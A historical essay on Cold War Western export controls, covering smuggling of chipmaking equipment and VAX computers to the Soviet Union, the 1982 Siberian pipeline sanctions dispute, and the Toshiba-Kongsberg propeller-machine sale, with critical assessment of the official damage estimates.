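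Bruchhausen himself came to trial much later, and a federal judge found him guilty on 15 counts of fraud in February 1987 (Los Angeles Times, *W. German Who Sent U.S. Gear to Soviets Convicted*, 1987). She sentenced him to 15 years in prison and fined him $15,000 for exports worth more than $6 million. Prosecutors had asked for the maximum of 20 years, citing "incalculable damage" to American security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc*. His lawyer replied that the Soviets would not catch up even if they had the blueprints to everything.

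### Müller and the VAX computers

American prosecutors had charged Müller over his dealings in the mid-1970s, but he went home to West Germany, which did not extradite people for breaking American export law. Nunn was astonished that an ally the United States was paying to defend could shelter a man accused of arming the other side. Müller went on to deliver computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars between 1978 and 1983. At one time he had more than 75 companies in six countries.

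His best-known shipment was of VAX computers, powerful minicomputers made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation. The Soviets wanted them largely for designing chips, but engineers could also use them to simulate missile flights or direct anti-aircraft fire. In 1983 Müller's companies bought the machines in the United States and sent them to a front company in South Africa. From there they went to a second front company in West Germany and then towards Sweden, the last stop before the Soviet Union.

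West German and Swedish customs officers seized part of the consignment in late 1983 and early 1984. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* (1984) reported that they recovered seven of the fifteen containers. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official responsible for technology controls, told the magazine that most of the equipment got through. A year later the Office of the Secretary of Defense gave a more favorable account, stating that "much of it" had been seized. Accounts of the computers also differ. The Pentagon paper describes an attempt to ship seven large VAX machines, while the magazine mentions two seized VAX 11/782s and some 30 tons of other equipment.

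The magazine also reported that the shipment saved Moscow five years in computing, data communications, software and chip technology, and called this a conservative estimate. That is hard to believe, because a VAX could help engineers lay out a circuit but could not supply pure silicon or keep a furnace at the right temperature. Some of the systems that arrived may also have been incomplete, with their other parts in customs warehouses.

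Galeev and Sastry note that the United States responded strongly to the sale of machine tools for Soviet submarine propellers, which came to light in 1987, but not to the Bruchhausen or VAX cases. Still, the seizures showed that customs officers in two European countries, one of them outside CoCom, would act on a warning. The Bruchhausen network had shipped equipment through Europe for years without that kind of interruption.

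### Where the official figures came from

The US government had no good estimate of Soviet acquisitions before 1981. Admiral Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director, told senators in May 1982 that their staff had asked for information and received inadequate answers because nobody in intelligence had treated the subject as a priority. The agencies began a six-month joint study in March 1981, and Inman called the results startling. He testified that Soviet and Eastern European intelligence services had obtained "about 70 percent" of the militarily useful technology that the Soviets had acquired from the West, and that other Soviet bodies had obtained the remaining 20 to 30 percent. Some accounts of his testimony give a figure of 75 percent, which fits that range, but Inman did not use it.

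The Pentagon's 1985 paper updated the public version of this study with far more detail, including statistics from the VPK's annual reports. It attributed the statistics only to information obtained by the United States and its allies. Historians generally identify the main source as the Farewell documents. Farewell was the French code name for Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in Directorate T who gave French intelligence several thousand pages of its papers in 1981 and 1982. France passed them to the United States. The documents are unusually good evidence of what Soviet officials requested and what they told their superiors they had received.

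According to these records, the intelligence services filled 60 to 70 per cent of the VPK's completed requirements in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and about 90 per cent of those that Soviet officials considered most significant. The paper also gives a figure of 76 per cent, which is easily confused with Inman's but is the share of the most significant acquisitions that were classified, embargoed or otherwise under Western government control.

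In the paper's best-known estimate, Pentagon analysts wrote that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years in 1985. They attributed the change largely to the equipment that Soviet buyers had diverted.

### What the figures counted

Inman's 70 per cent is the share of the technology that the intelligence services collected, though people often take it as the share that was stolen. The services bought openly where they could and illegally if that failed, and used espionage as a last resort. About 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents the VPK programme gathered each year were unclassified. A requirement could be met with a secret radar manual or with papers from a public conference.

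The number of acquisitions is also a poor measure of their use. Soviet industry received more than 30,000 pieces of hardware and 400,000 documents through the VPK between 1976 and 1980. About half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents helped to improve a military project. In the early 1980s more than 5,000 research projects a year, nearly all of them, benefited from Western material, but often only slightly. The material redirected about a hundred projects a year and prompted several hundred new ones. In most of the others it only raised what Soviet officials called the "technical level".

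These figures all cover research, so they cannot show what share of the acquisitions reached production, and they mostly leave out the bulk purchases that equipped the chip plants. The best evidence for those purchases is a count of machines delivered. In its secret report *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (February 1982), the CIA judged that the chipmaking equipment the Soviets had acquired would, "if combined", meet all their military needs for high-quality chips. That condition matters because even the complete Japanese memory plant in Yerevan had produced only a small fraction of what it was built for. The CIA also conceded in the report that the effect of East-West trade on Soviet military power "cannot be easily quantified".

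Nearly everyone who supplied a number had a reason to prefer a high one. The Defense Department wanted tighter controls. Inman told the senators that the intelligence agencies needed more analysts and the FBI more staff, and the CIA's director had already set up a new committee on the subject. On the Soviet side, collectors wanted credit for what they had brought in, and managers who claimed large savings could expect to receive more. The Pentagon's analysts warned that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to enhance their own role, but still described the reported savings as conservative.

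Those savings came to 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. Over the same five years the VPK would have reserved about 2.5 billion roubles for purchases. It probably spent much less, because it filled only about a third of its requirements each year, but American officials were still wrong to describe the programme as nearly free.

Some witnesses disagreed. Charles Lecht, a software executive, told the senators that the Soviets bought hardly any American computers and could make most of what they did buy or get it elsewhere. He had spent his career in an industry that wanted to export, but he agreed that the stolen technology was a serious problem.

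### Did the lead really fall by half?

If the Pentagon's estimate is right, Soviet chipmakers moved from the Western level of about 1964 to that of about 1980 in a decade, during a period when Western chips were improving very fast. The starting point looks too low, because Soviet samples from 1972 and 1973 copied a Motorola series that came out after the mid-1960s. The Soviets were therefore less than ten years behind in what they could make at all, though they may well have been ten years behind in what they could make in quantity.

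The 1985 end point may be based on the ability to copy a chip, which is an easier test than volume production. Soviet engineers had copied the Intel 8080, an American microprocessor of 1974, so closely that they kept part of its product number. William Casey, the CIA's director, said that some Soviet chips reproduced the flaws of the American samples. Such a copy shows that a laboratory or factory has mastered one design, but not how many good chips the factory makes each month. If analysts compared volume production in the mid-1970s with the best copies in 1985, the lead would seem to shrink even if Soviet factories had improved only a little.

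Other official estimates differ from this one. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress in 1984 that the American lead in computers and microelectronics had fallen from 10 to 12 years to between three and five. But he dated the larger lead to the mid-1960s, when the integrated circuit was only about seven years old. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. If he meant the whole lead, then by his estimate it was no greater in 1978 than the Pentagon said it was in 1985.

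The National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984) summarizes a secret estimate from 1983. In it, American intelligence agencies put the Soviet Union about five years behind in military technology overall and five to 15 years behind in computing. They found "serious shortcomings" in how the Soviets designed, manufactured and checked the quality of their chips, and did not expect them to keep up with the West. But they agreed that acquired technology had been a major factor in Soviet advances since the early 1970s.

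The Western lead in microelectronics therefore probably shrank, and Western machines probably contributed much to this, since the Soviets could not have built many of them for years. But how much the lead shrank is very uncertain. For mass-produced chips, the gap in 1985 was probably wider than four to six years.

### Spare parts, silicon and skilled staff

Smuggled chipmaking equipment wears out, and its new owner cannot call the manufacturer for repairs. Baker compared this to a half-life, with half the systems in use failing after a certain time and the most advanced failing soonest. Soviet buyers understood the problem and usually ordered four of everything. Baker suspected that they ran two and kept two for parts. If so, half of the equipment in the official totals was never used to make chips.

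Baker saw an opportunity because the high-pressure oxidation systems should have needed parts by 1982, and so few companies made them that officials could warn each one to look out for unfamiliar customers. The Department of Energy had already done this with equipment for nuclear weapons. It told suppliers what a particular country was likely to order, the suppliers reported the inquiries, and the equipment was never shipped.

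The Soviet Union also needed a continuing supply of materials. Until 1980 it legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, mainly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. After the West restricted these sales, Soviet buyers obtained silicon through third countries. More advanced chips required purer silicon, which fewer firms could supply.

Skilled people were the hardest to obtain. Müller's circle included a man whose job was to teach Soviet engineers how to make chips and use the equipment, and some dealers installed and serviced what they sold. Two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, disappeared during the Rosenberg spy case around 1950. *The American Connection to Soviet Microelectronics* (Kuchment, 1985) established that they went on to work in Soviet electronics. But the Soviet Union rarely attracted people like them, and it had too few computers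 to give its own students enough practice. Baker had also been struck by the almost fanatical care of workers in American chip plants. Soviet production quotas gave workers little reason to be as careful.

These were all problems of absorption, a country's ability to put acquired technology into production, spread it and improve on it. They were likely to get worse. To copy a chip, engineers had to trace its connections, understand how the parts worked together and master the steps for making it. The Pentagon's analysts noted that new American and Japanese chips had hundreds of thousands of connections, and expected copying to take so much longer that the Soviet gap in microelectronics would widen again. Each new generation of chips also needed new machines, which gave Western governments another chance to block their sale.

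## The 1982 Siberian gas pipeline dispute

In the summer of 1982, large European firms openly shipped equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, as their governments had told them to. The shipments broke only American rules, whereas the dealers who smuggled chipmaking equipment to the Soviet Union broke rules that every CoCom member had accepted. The pipeline dispute was over extraterritorial control, a claim by one government to regulate sales that foreign firms make from foreign soil.

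### The gas contracts

The Soviet Union planned to build a roughly 3,000-mile pipeline from the Urengoi gas field in western Siberia to the West European network. Hardt and Gold (1982) reported in *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for Congress, that it would carry 40 billion cubic metres a year and triple Soviet gas exports to Western Europe. The West German company Ruhrgas signed for 10.5 billion cubic metres a year on 20 November 1981, and Gaz de France for 8 billion in January 1982.

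The buyers hoped to rely less on OPEC oil. They also wanted the equipment orders. In *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), an update of its earlier study, the Office of Technology Assessment judged these orders at least as important to the buyers as the gas. Europe was in recession, and Soviet orders for this line and several domestic ones might reach $10 billion to $15 billion. French and West German banks lent the Soviets most of the money for the compressors, at a nominal interest rate of 7.8 per cent.

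President Reagan argued against the project to the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, in April 1981 and to several leaders at a summit in July. He offered American coal and help with nuclear power as alternatives. By then the Europeans had largely committed themselves to the project.

West Germans also remembered giving way to the United States once before. A newspaper article in the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982) recounts how three West German steel companies agreed in October 1962 to sell the Soviet Union $28 million of large pipe for an oil pipeline. The United States persuaded NATO to pass a resolution against such sales. The West German government blocked the deal and nearly lost its majority over it, while Britain, Italy, Japan and Sweden went on selling. Soviet factories, which had made no pipe of that size in 1961, were making 600,000 tons a year by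 1965, and the pipeline opened only slightly late.

### The first sanctions

Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981 and suppressed the Solidarity trade union. On 29 December Reagan said that the Soviet Union bore "heavy and direct responsibility" for the crackdown, and he stopped licensing exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union.

The order hurt two American firms in particular. General Electric could no longer export $175 million of turbine rotors and other parts. Caterpillar lost a sale of 200 pipelaying machines, worth $80 million to $100 million by different accounts, although its licence already barred their use on the export line. In early February the Japanese government let Komatsu complete a sale of similar machines.

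### How a few turbine parts gave Washington a claim

Gas loses pressure as it travels, so a long pipeline needs compressor stations. This one needed about 42, with compressors driven by 25-megawatt gas turbines of General Electric design. AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy built the turbines under licence but relied on General Electric for the rotors, the spinning shafts that carry the blades. The United States did not make the large steel pipe that the Soviets needed most, so once Komatsu had replaced Caterpillar, the rotors were the only real American leverage over the project.

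The December rules let a foreign firm export goods that contained no American parts or materials, unless it had used American technology received after August 1978. This left a gap, because General Electric had also licensed a French firm, Alsthom-Atlantique, which had the equipment to make the rotors itself.

Officials discussed closing the gap in February 1982, in papers released as the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982). The Commerce Department thought wider controls were much more likely to delay the pipeline, but warned that foreign customers might turn to non-American suppliers. The State Department called the legal authority over licensees "murky" and said the allies thought Washington was using Poland as an excuse to attack the pipeline. The Treasury feared that allied courts would make the controls unenforceable.

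Reagan first tried to get the allies to tighten credit to the East. At the Versailles summit in early June they promised "commercial prudence" in their lending, but President Mitterrand of France promptly denied that this would change French policy. On 18 June Reagan extended the sanctions to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American firms. In his statement he gave a single objective, "to advance reconciliation in Poland" (Reagan Library 1982).

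The new rules extended American jurisdiction in two ways. First, they barred European subsidiaries of American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, even if the equipment was entirely European. Second, they used the foreign direct product rule broadly to cover goods made with American technical data, if an American firm received royalties for the data or the foreign firm had promised to obey American export rules. The United States had required this promise in technology licences since the early 1950s, so General Electric's licensees had already made it. Both restrictions applied even to contracts signed before June.

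### European orders and American penalties

Within days, the European Community's foreign ministers declared the extension illegal. In July the French government ordered its companies to deliver on schedule. On 3 August Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to order John Brown and three other companies to honour their contracts.

Dresser Industries of Dallas told its subsidiary Dresser France to stop work, but the French government invoked a 1959 law to requisition the subsidiary's services. On 26 August a freighter left Le Havre with three of Dresser France's compressors, and the Commerce Department immediately cut the company off from all American goods and technology. A Dresser executive said the ban would not affect the pipeline order.

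Within a week, four senior officials, including the secretaries of state, commerce and the Treasury, advised Reagan to soften the penalties. The table combines details from Hardt and Gold and from OTA.

| Firm | Pipeline order | American penalty in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Dresser France | 21 compressors | Cut off from all American goods in August; from oil and gas goods only after early September |
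| Creusot-Loire (France) | Compressor stations | Cut off from all American goods in August; from oil and gas goods only after late October |
| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | Compressor stations | Cut off from oil and gas goods in September |
| John Brown (Britain) | 21 turbines | Cut off from oil and gas goods in September |
| AEG-Kanis (West Germany) | 47 turbines | Cut off from oil and gas goods in October |

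AEG-Kanis's contract was worth $265 million, and its parent company had filed for receivership in August. The Commerce Department estimated that the controls would cost American firms $300 million to $600 million in exports over three years, and that the June extension of the controls to subsidiaries and licensees could cost up to $1.6 billion. Factories in allied countries would therefore have borne most of the cost.

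### The legal arguments

The European Community (1982) set out its objections in a note to the State and Commerce departments on 12 August. International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do abroad. The turbine makers were working in Europe, and the International Court of Justice had held in the Barcelona Traction case that a company's nationality depends mainly on where it is incorporated and has its registered office. The Community added that goods and technology have no nationality.

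The American argument was strongest against the licensees, because they had accepted the clause in exchange for General Electric's technology. The Community replied that a private contract cannot enlarge a government's jurisdiction, and that a company cannot sign away its own government's right to object. This seems correct about the powers of states, but the firms were still in breach of a promise. The clause did not justify the American claim over subsidiaries that used no American technology.

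The Community also pointed out that American law barred American companies from joining certain foreign boycotts. When President Carter restricted grain sales after the invasion of Afghanistan, he let existing contracts stand.

A federal judge refused Dresser's request for a temporary order against the penalties, finding that it had shown neither irreparable harm nor a reasonable chance of winning at trial. Reagan lifted the sanctions before any American court had decided how far they reached. One American lawyer thought they might cover a British bank that financed the sale of German trucks with American tyres to a Moroccan subsidiary of Creusot-Loire that delivered heating oil. OTA considered it disingenuous to suggest that officials would enforce the rules that way, but thought the mere possibility was bad for trade.

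### Foreign policy presented as security

CoCom's members had never agreed to embargo this equipment. France did not submit its sale of electronic controls for the pipeline to CoCom, because it considered them non-strategic once the seller had removed some computer technology. The Reagan administration itself issued the sanctions under the foreign policy section of the Export Administration Act, not the national security section. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the allies objected to American attempts to pass off foreign policy aims as security.

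OTA found that officials had at various times justified the sanctions as a protest over Poland and forced labour, and as a way to prevent European dependence on Soviet gas, slow the Soviet economy and deny Moscow foreign currency. These aims called for different policies. A protest over Poland should end when Poland's government relents, whereas an effort to weaken the Soviet economy has no obvious end. The New York Times reported that the June decision was a victory for officials who wanted more intense economic warfare.

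Some supporters of the sanctions also disliked the official reason for them. The Heritage Foundation's *Resisting Pipeline Pressures* (July 1982) argued that linking the pipeline to Poland was a mistake because the real issue was the security of the Western alliance.

American grain sales to the Soviet Union made the dispute worse. Reagan had ended Carter's grain embargo in April 1981, and on 30 July 1982, six weeks after extending the pipeline sanctions, he authorised talks on another year of sales. He argued that buying grain used up foreign currency the Soviets might otherwise spend on technology. The argument had some merit, since the pipeline would eventually earn them foreign currency. But Europeans noticed that the United States was protecting an export in which it led while restricting exports in which they had more at stake. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually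 a close ally of Reagan, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend."

### The case for stopping the pipeline

The best argument for the sanctions was that gas sales would give the Soviet Union money to spend on Western technology with military uses. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that these sales could earn as much as $11.1 billion a year by the mid-1980s. The estimate looks high. At the West German contract price of about $5.70 per million British thermal units, the 20 billion cubic metres a year that West Germany, France and Austria had agreed to buy would earn about $4 billion, and the pipeline's full 40 billion would earn about $8 billion. Even $4 billion was a large sum for a government that had recently been too short of foreign currency to make the down payment on its compressors.

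The worry about dependence was also reasonable. The European Community said gas from the line would provide less than 4 per cent of its energy in 1990, but a household with a gas boiler cannot easily switch to coal if the supply stops. In 1982 only West Germany claimed to have nearly complete back-up supplies. American officials could add that they had tried persuasion for more than a year and Western governments were subsidising some of the credit.

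If opponents could not stop the pipeline, they might still delay it until oil prices fell and Soviet gas looked less attractive. By the spring of 1983, European demand for additional Siberian gas had dropped, though the existing contracts remained in force.

All of this depended on the sanctions causing a long delay, and withholding rotors was a weak way to cause one. The Soviets had other turbines, and the Europeans had a French source of rotors. Washington could also press for higher interest rates on loans to the Soviets and more back-up gas for Europe without telling the British manufacturer John Brown what it could ship.

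### The settlement and the pipeline's schedule

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, although martial law was still in force in Poland. He announced that the allies had agreed to study energy, credit and strategic exports, and to sign no new Soviet gas contracts in the meantime. The allies gave up little by forgoing new contracts, because they needed less gas anyway. The French government denied that it had made any such bargain but took part in the studies.

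CoCom was to consider strengthening controls on strategic goods and adding oil and gas equipment to its list. The allies had agreed only to this review and had not committed to an embargo. The administration said that its firmness had made CoCom more cooperative. OTA reported in May 1983 that many informed observers gave more credit to carefully documented cases in which the Soviet military had used particular Western technologies. The allies accepted those cases because they already shared the aim of denying such technology to the Soviet military.

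In June 1982 American officials predicted that the sanctions would delay the pipeline by one to three years. Ed Hewett, a Soviet specialist at the Brookings Institution, told senators in July that a significant delay was unlikely. The Soviets could combine the European turbines they received with their own 10-megawatt models and a new 25-megawatt one, though they would have to redesign some of the stations. They reported assembling the first of the new turbines in Leningrad on 3 September. Their existing pipelines also had enough spare capacity for the first deliveries.

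OTA mentioned intelligence that tended to support the claim of a delay, but could not separate the effect of the sanctions from the usual lateness of large Soviet projects. The Soviet Union finished the line. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats it as virtually unaffected by the embargo, and a delay of years would be hard to reconcile with the turbines the Europeans had delivered by October.

### Did foreign firms design out American parts?

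A foreign manufacturer that fears American controls can redesign its product to contain nothing American. The Commerce Department foresaw something like this in February 1982. The European Community warned that firms would question the value of technical links with American partners, and Hewett told the Senate that any company choosing between American and Japanese technology now had to consider whether Washington might one day stop its exports.

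These were forecasts, but the pipeline case also provides hard evidence of lost customers. Before Carter first restricted oil and gas equipment in 1978, Caterpillar had 85 per cent of the Soviet market for pipelayers and Komatsu had 15 per cent. By 1983, according to Caterpillar, the shares had reversed. That March, Komatsu won a $210 million order for 500 more machines, and the Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that Caterpillar had been unable to regain its Soviet business. Komatsu had also offered competitive prices and credit, so the sanctions may not explain the whole loss.

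A later case offers better evidence of redesign. After the United States tightened its controls on satellites, foreign makers began to advertise models free of American parts. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes a fall in American firms' share of the world market, from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005, to such restrictions. Redesign takes years, but the pipeline sanctions on European firms lasted less than five months. Dutch and Japanese makers of chip machinery, whom Washington now presses to limit sales to China, have had longer to consider redesigning their products.

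Congress created a different kind of extraterritorial power in 1988, after the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale came to light. Bown explains that the government could now punish foreign firms for breaking CoCom's rules by banning imports of their products or refusing to buy from them. It could also sue them for the cost of restoring American military preparedness. Because these were CoCom's rules, a firm could no longer object that its own government had never agreed to them. But Bown notes that heavier penalties gave allies a reason to resist adding new products to the list, and CoCom dissolved before it became clear how much this mattered.

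## The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In 1987 Americans learned that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, had sold a Leningrad shipyard equipment for cutting submarine propellers. Unlike the European turbine makers in the pipeline dispute, who had obeyed their own governments, the two firms broke rules that Japan and Norway had accepted. They shipped the equipment directly to the Soviet Union under false descriptions, whereas smugglers of chipmaking equipment used chains of front companies.

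### How Toshiba Machine changed its mind

Much of the inside account of the sale comes from an inquiry by an American law firm. Toshiba Corporation, which owned 50.8 per cent of Toshiba Machine, paid for the inquiry and had a strong interest in showing that only the subsidiary was to blame. The lawyers reached that conclusion and criticized the subsidiary harshly.

According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, Soviet buyers first asked Toshiba Machine for advanced milling machines in the mid-1970s. The company refused, and the order apparently went to a French rival, Ratier-Forest. When Soviet officials hinted at renewed interest in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business".

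The French government later played down its firms' sales. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes the government as saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits, that détente had been "in vogue" and that CoCom "did not work very well". Toshiba Machine had once obeyed the embargo and lost the business, but the Soviet Union got the machines anyway.

### The machines and the licence papers

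A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool, and each of its axes is a direction in which it can independently move or turn the tool or the workpiece. Two axes are enough for simple boring, but a propeller blade curves and twists along its whole length, so the tool has to change position and angle at the same time. A computer called a numerical controller coordinates these movements. Shipyards could instead grind blades by hand against templates, but this was slow and left each blade slightly different.

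CoCom barred sales to the Soviet bloc of milling machines with more than two axes. The table is based on King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) and includes the descriptions given to the Japanese licensing officials.

| | First sale | Second sale |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | April 1981 | April 1983 |
| Machines | Four MBP-110s with nine axes | Four MF-series machines with five axes |
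| Price | $17.4 million | $10.7 million |
| Licence description | A two-axis model, the TDP 70/110 | Drilling machines |
| In use in Leningrad | Two by December 1983, the others later | All by late 1984 |

The MBP-110 stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape propellers 30 feet across. Kongsberg supplied the NC-2000 controllers and the software for designing and making propellers. The company told the Norwegian trade ministry that the controllers were for simpler machines.

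*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) traced the first sale through five contracts. A Soviet importer with KGB connections approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, which brought in Toshiba Machine. The large trading house C. Itoh handled the export, and Kongsberg and Toshiba Machine each paid Wako Koeki a finder's fee. The false papers named a civilian plant in Leningrad as the destination, but the machines went to the Baltic shipyard.

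Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) both promoted and licensed exports. Its inspectors did not question the application, although the model it named, the TDP 70/110, did not appear in Toshiba Machine's sales brochures. Nor did they notice that the company shipped a different machine. A Japanese newspaper reported that a MITI official had written a memo advising the company on CoCom's procedures. Some people read the memo as a guide to evasion, but it might have been ordinary advice to an applicant.

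The deception continued after the licences were granted. Engineers at the Japanese plant showed Soviet visitors simple functions during working hours and the machines' full capabilities after everyone else had gone home. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* reports that the firms altered the first four machines to a lower standard for shipping, and that Kongsberg employees restored them in Leningrad. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips there over eighteen months to install the machines. The contracts also included five years of service and spare parts, whereas Soviet buyers of smuggled chipmaking equipment had to hoard spares.

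Toshiba Machine's leaders approved the scheme and Wako Koeki's staff knew about it, but C. Itoh seems not to have been told. It is harder to establish what Kongsberg's top managers knew. King's College London suggests that the company's ties to the Norwegian state made investigators reluctant to inquire further.

### An insider's complaint

Kazuo Kumagai had managed Wako Koeki's Moscow office. Japanese officials alleged that in December 1985 he threatened to reveal the sale unless someone paid him, and that he wrote to CoCom when nobody did. In other accounts, he wrote to MITI. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from several clues.

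MITI investigated in early 1986, but Toshiba Machine's staff lied to the ministry and burned records in the factory furnaces, and the inquiry failed. In December two senior Pentagon officials, Fred Iklé and Stephen Bryen, took their evidence to Tokyo. According to a press account in the files of the Reagan Library, Japanese officials indignantly replied that none of the machines had gone to the Soviet Union, and within a month their government declared the case closed. Bryen's group then told CoCom's annual meeting in Paris about the sale on 28 January 1987.

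The Washington Times published the story on 20 March. MITI asked Toshiba Machine again and received more false statements, this time stamped with the company president's seal. The truth came out only after police raided the company on 30 April and questioned its employees, one of them for 22 days.

### What makes a propeller noisy

Propellers make two kinds of noise that matter to a navy listening for submarines. The first comes from cavitation, which happens when the pressure on one side of a fast-moving blade falls so low that the water forms small bubbles of vapour, which collapse noisily. Bumps and errors in the blade's shape make cavitation start at lower speeds. The second is a regular beat, called a blade tonal, which the blades make as they pass through the uneven wake behind the hull and its fins. Strongly curved blades enter the wake gradually, which softens the beat.

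A machine that cuts such curves accurately and makes every blade alike can therefore help with both. Low-frequency sound also carries a long way underwater. Ira Dyer, an ocean engineer, said listeners off Virginia could hear one watt of sound from a submarine propeller in the Strait of Gibraltar.

But propellers are only one source of noise. Pumps, turbines and gears shake the hull, and they may be louder than the propeller when a submarine is moving slowly at depth and its propeller does not cavitate. Designers have to reduce that noise by mounting the machinery on flexible supports, and a milling machine does not help with that.

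### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

The Pentagon at first said Toshiba Machine's tools had given the Soviet Union the technology for thinner, quieter propellers. By March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, American authorities had contradicted one another about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

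The dates suggest that Soviet work on quieter submarines began before Toshiba Machine's first tools were running. The Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was already much quieter than earlier Soviet attack submarines. Wrubel cites a claim that three newer types, which NATO called Mike, Sierra and Akula, were 100 times quieter than older ones. The Soviets launched the first of each in 1983 or 1984, so their designers must have settled the hulls and machinery well before the tools were running. The shipyard could still have fitted better propellers later.

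The Soviet navy also had a reason to seek quieter submarines before it had these tools. John Walker, an American naval officer, sold secrets to the KGB from the late 1960s and pleaded guilty in 1985. His spy ring told the Soviets that the US Navy could track their submarines by their noise. This information may have prompted the search for milling machines, but it would also have encouraged the Soviets to make their submarines quieter in every other way.

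The French machines also make it harder to attribute the improvement to the Japanese ones. Toshiba Machine employees who visited the Baltic shipyard said they saw a French machine cutting a "very twisted propeller" of the kind suited to quiet submarines. American officials also changed their minds about which Japanese machines mattered, and came to believe that the five-axis models cut submarine propellers while the larger nine-axis ones cut propellers for aircraft carriers. The five-axis machines were not all operating until late 1984, which makes it even less likely that they began the improvement.

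The sale probably let the Soviets make good propellers faster, more consistently, and for more submarines. That was a military gain of the kind CoCom existed to prevent. But Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter, and the shipyard already had at least one machine that could do similar work.

### Estimates of the damage

One Pentagon official thought the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and that regaining the American advantage would cost $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years. Another estimate was more than $10 billion to modify detection equipment, and Bown cites one of $8 billion for new ways to track submarines. According to King's College London, claims range from $1 billion to $100 billion.

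The estimates differed so much partly because people disagreed about how far away the US Navy could now hear a Soviet submarine. Senator Jesse Helms said the distance had fallen from 200 miles to 10, while Representative Duncan Hunter said it had halved. The area one listener can cover is proportional to the square of this distance, so Helms's figures imply that coverage fell by a factor of 400, and Hunter's imply a factor of 4. Hunter wanted 30 more nuclear submarines, at a cost of $30 billion.

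All of these figures estimate the cost of an American response to quieter Soviet submarines in general. Estimating the damage from this sale would mean subtracting what the Soviets would have achieved with French machines and their own engineering. The United States would also have spent some of the money anyway. It had already spent more than $1.4 billion designing a new attack submarine, the Seawolf, and that could not have been a response to a sale it had only just discovered.

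### Prosecutions and new laws in Japan and Norway

On 15 May 1987 the Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year. The ban cost the company an estimated $100 million or more, about 12 per cent of its exports. C. Itoh lost the right to sell machine tools to those countries for three months. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, as did the president and chairman of its parent, Toshiba Corporation.

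In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences of ten months and a year. It convicted them only of supplying parts and software after the sale. The cover-up had spared them the main charge, selling the machines themselves, because a three-year time limit had run out. The fine was less than a thousandth of the price of the first four machines. Bown contrasts it with Toshiba's $17 billion in annual revenue, but that was the revenue of the parent company, and the court had fined the subsidiary.

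Norway's time limit for prosecution was only two years. Police had charged one person by the time it expired on 4 June 1987, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). The government closed Kongsberg Trading, the subsidiary that had handled the sale, and proposed a law with a ten-year time limit and prison terms of up to five years. The law would also cover services and goods in transit.

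Norwegian police found that the problem was much larger than one sale. In a report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, they traced 140 Kongsberg controllers that reached the Soviet Union and China between 1974 and 1984, mostly attached to machines from other European firms. The newspaper linked the controllers to silent propellers, but many went to factories that made equipment for nuclear power stations.

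Japan's parliament raised the maximum prison term from three years to five in September 1987 and extended the time limit to match. As the National Academies explain, it also let MITI restrict exports for international security reasons as well as economic ones. MITI planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Japan also helped repair some of the damage when its navy began joint research with the American navy on detecting submarines.

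### What the American sanctions covered

On 30 June 1987 the US Senate voted 92 to 5 for an amendment by Senator Jake Garn that would have banned imports from Toshiba Corporation, Kongsberg and their subsidiaries for two to five years. The next day members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. A full ban could have cost Toshiba $2.8 billion to $4 billion a year in sales.

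The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. In a September paper (Reagan Library, 1987), it argued that the real problem was in national control systems, which only the allied governments could fix. The State Department warned that punishing allied firms would weaken support for the improvements those governments were making and might invite retaliation. IBM, Motorola, Hewlett-Packard and other American companies lobbied against the ban because they depended on Toshiba's products. Apple, for instance, had no other supplier for one of its printers.

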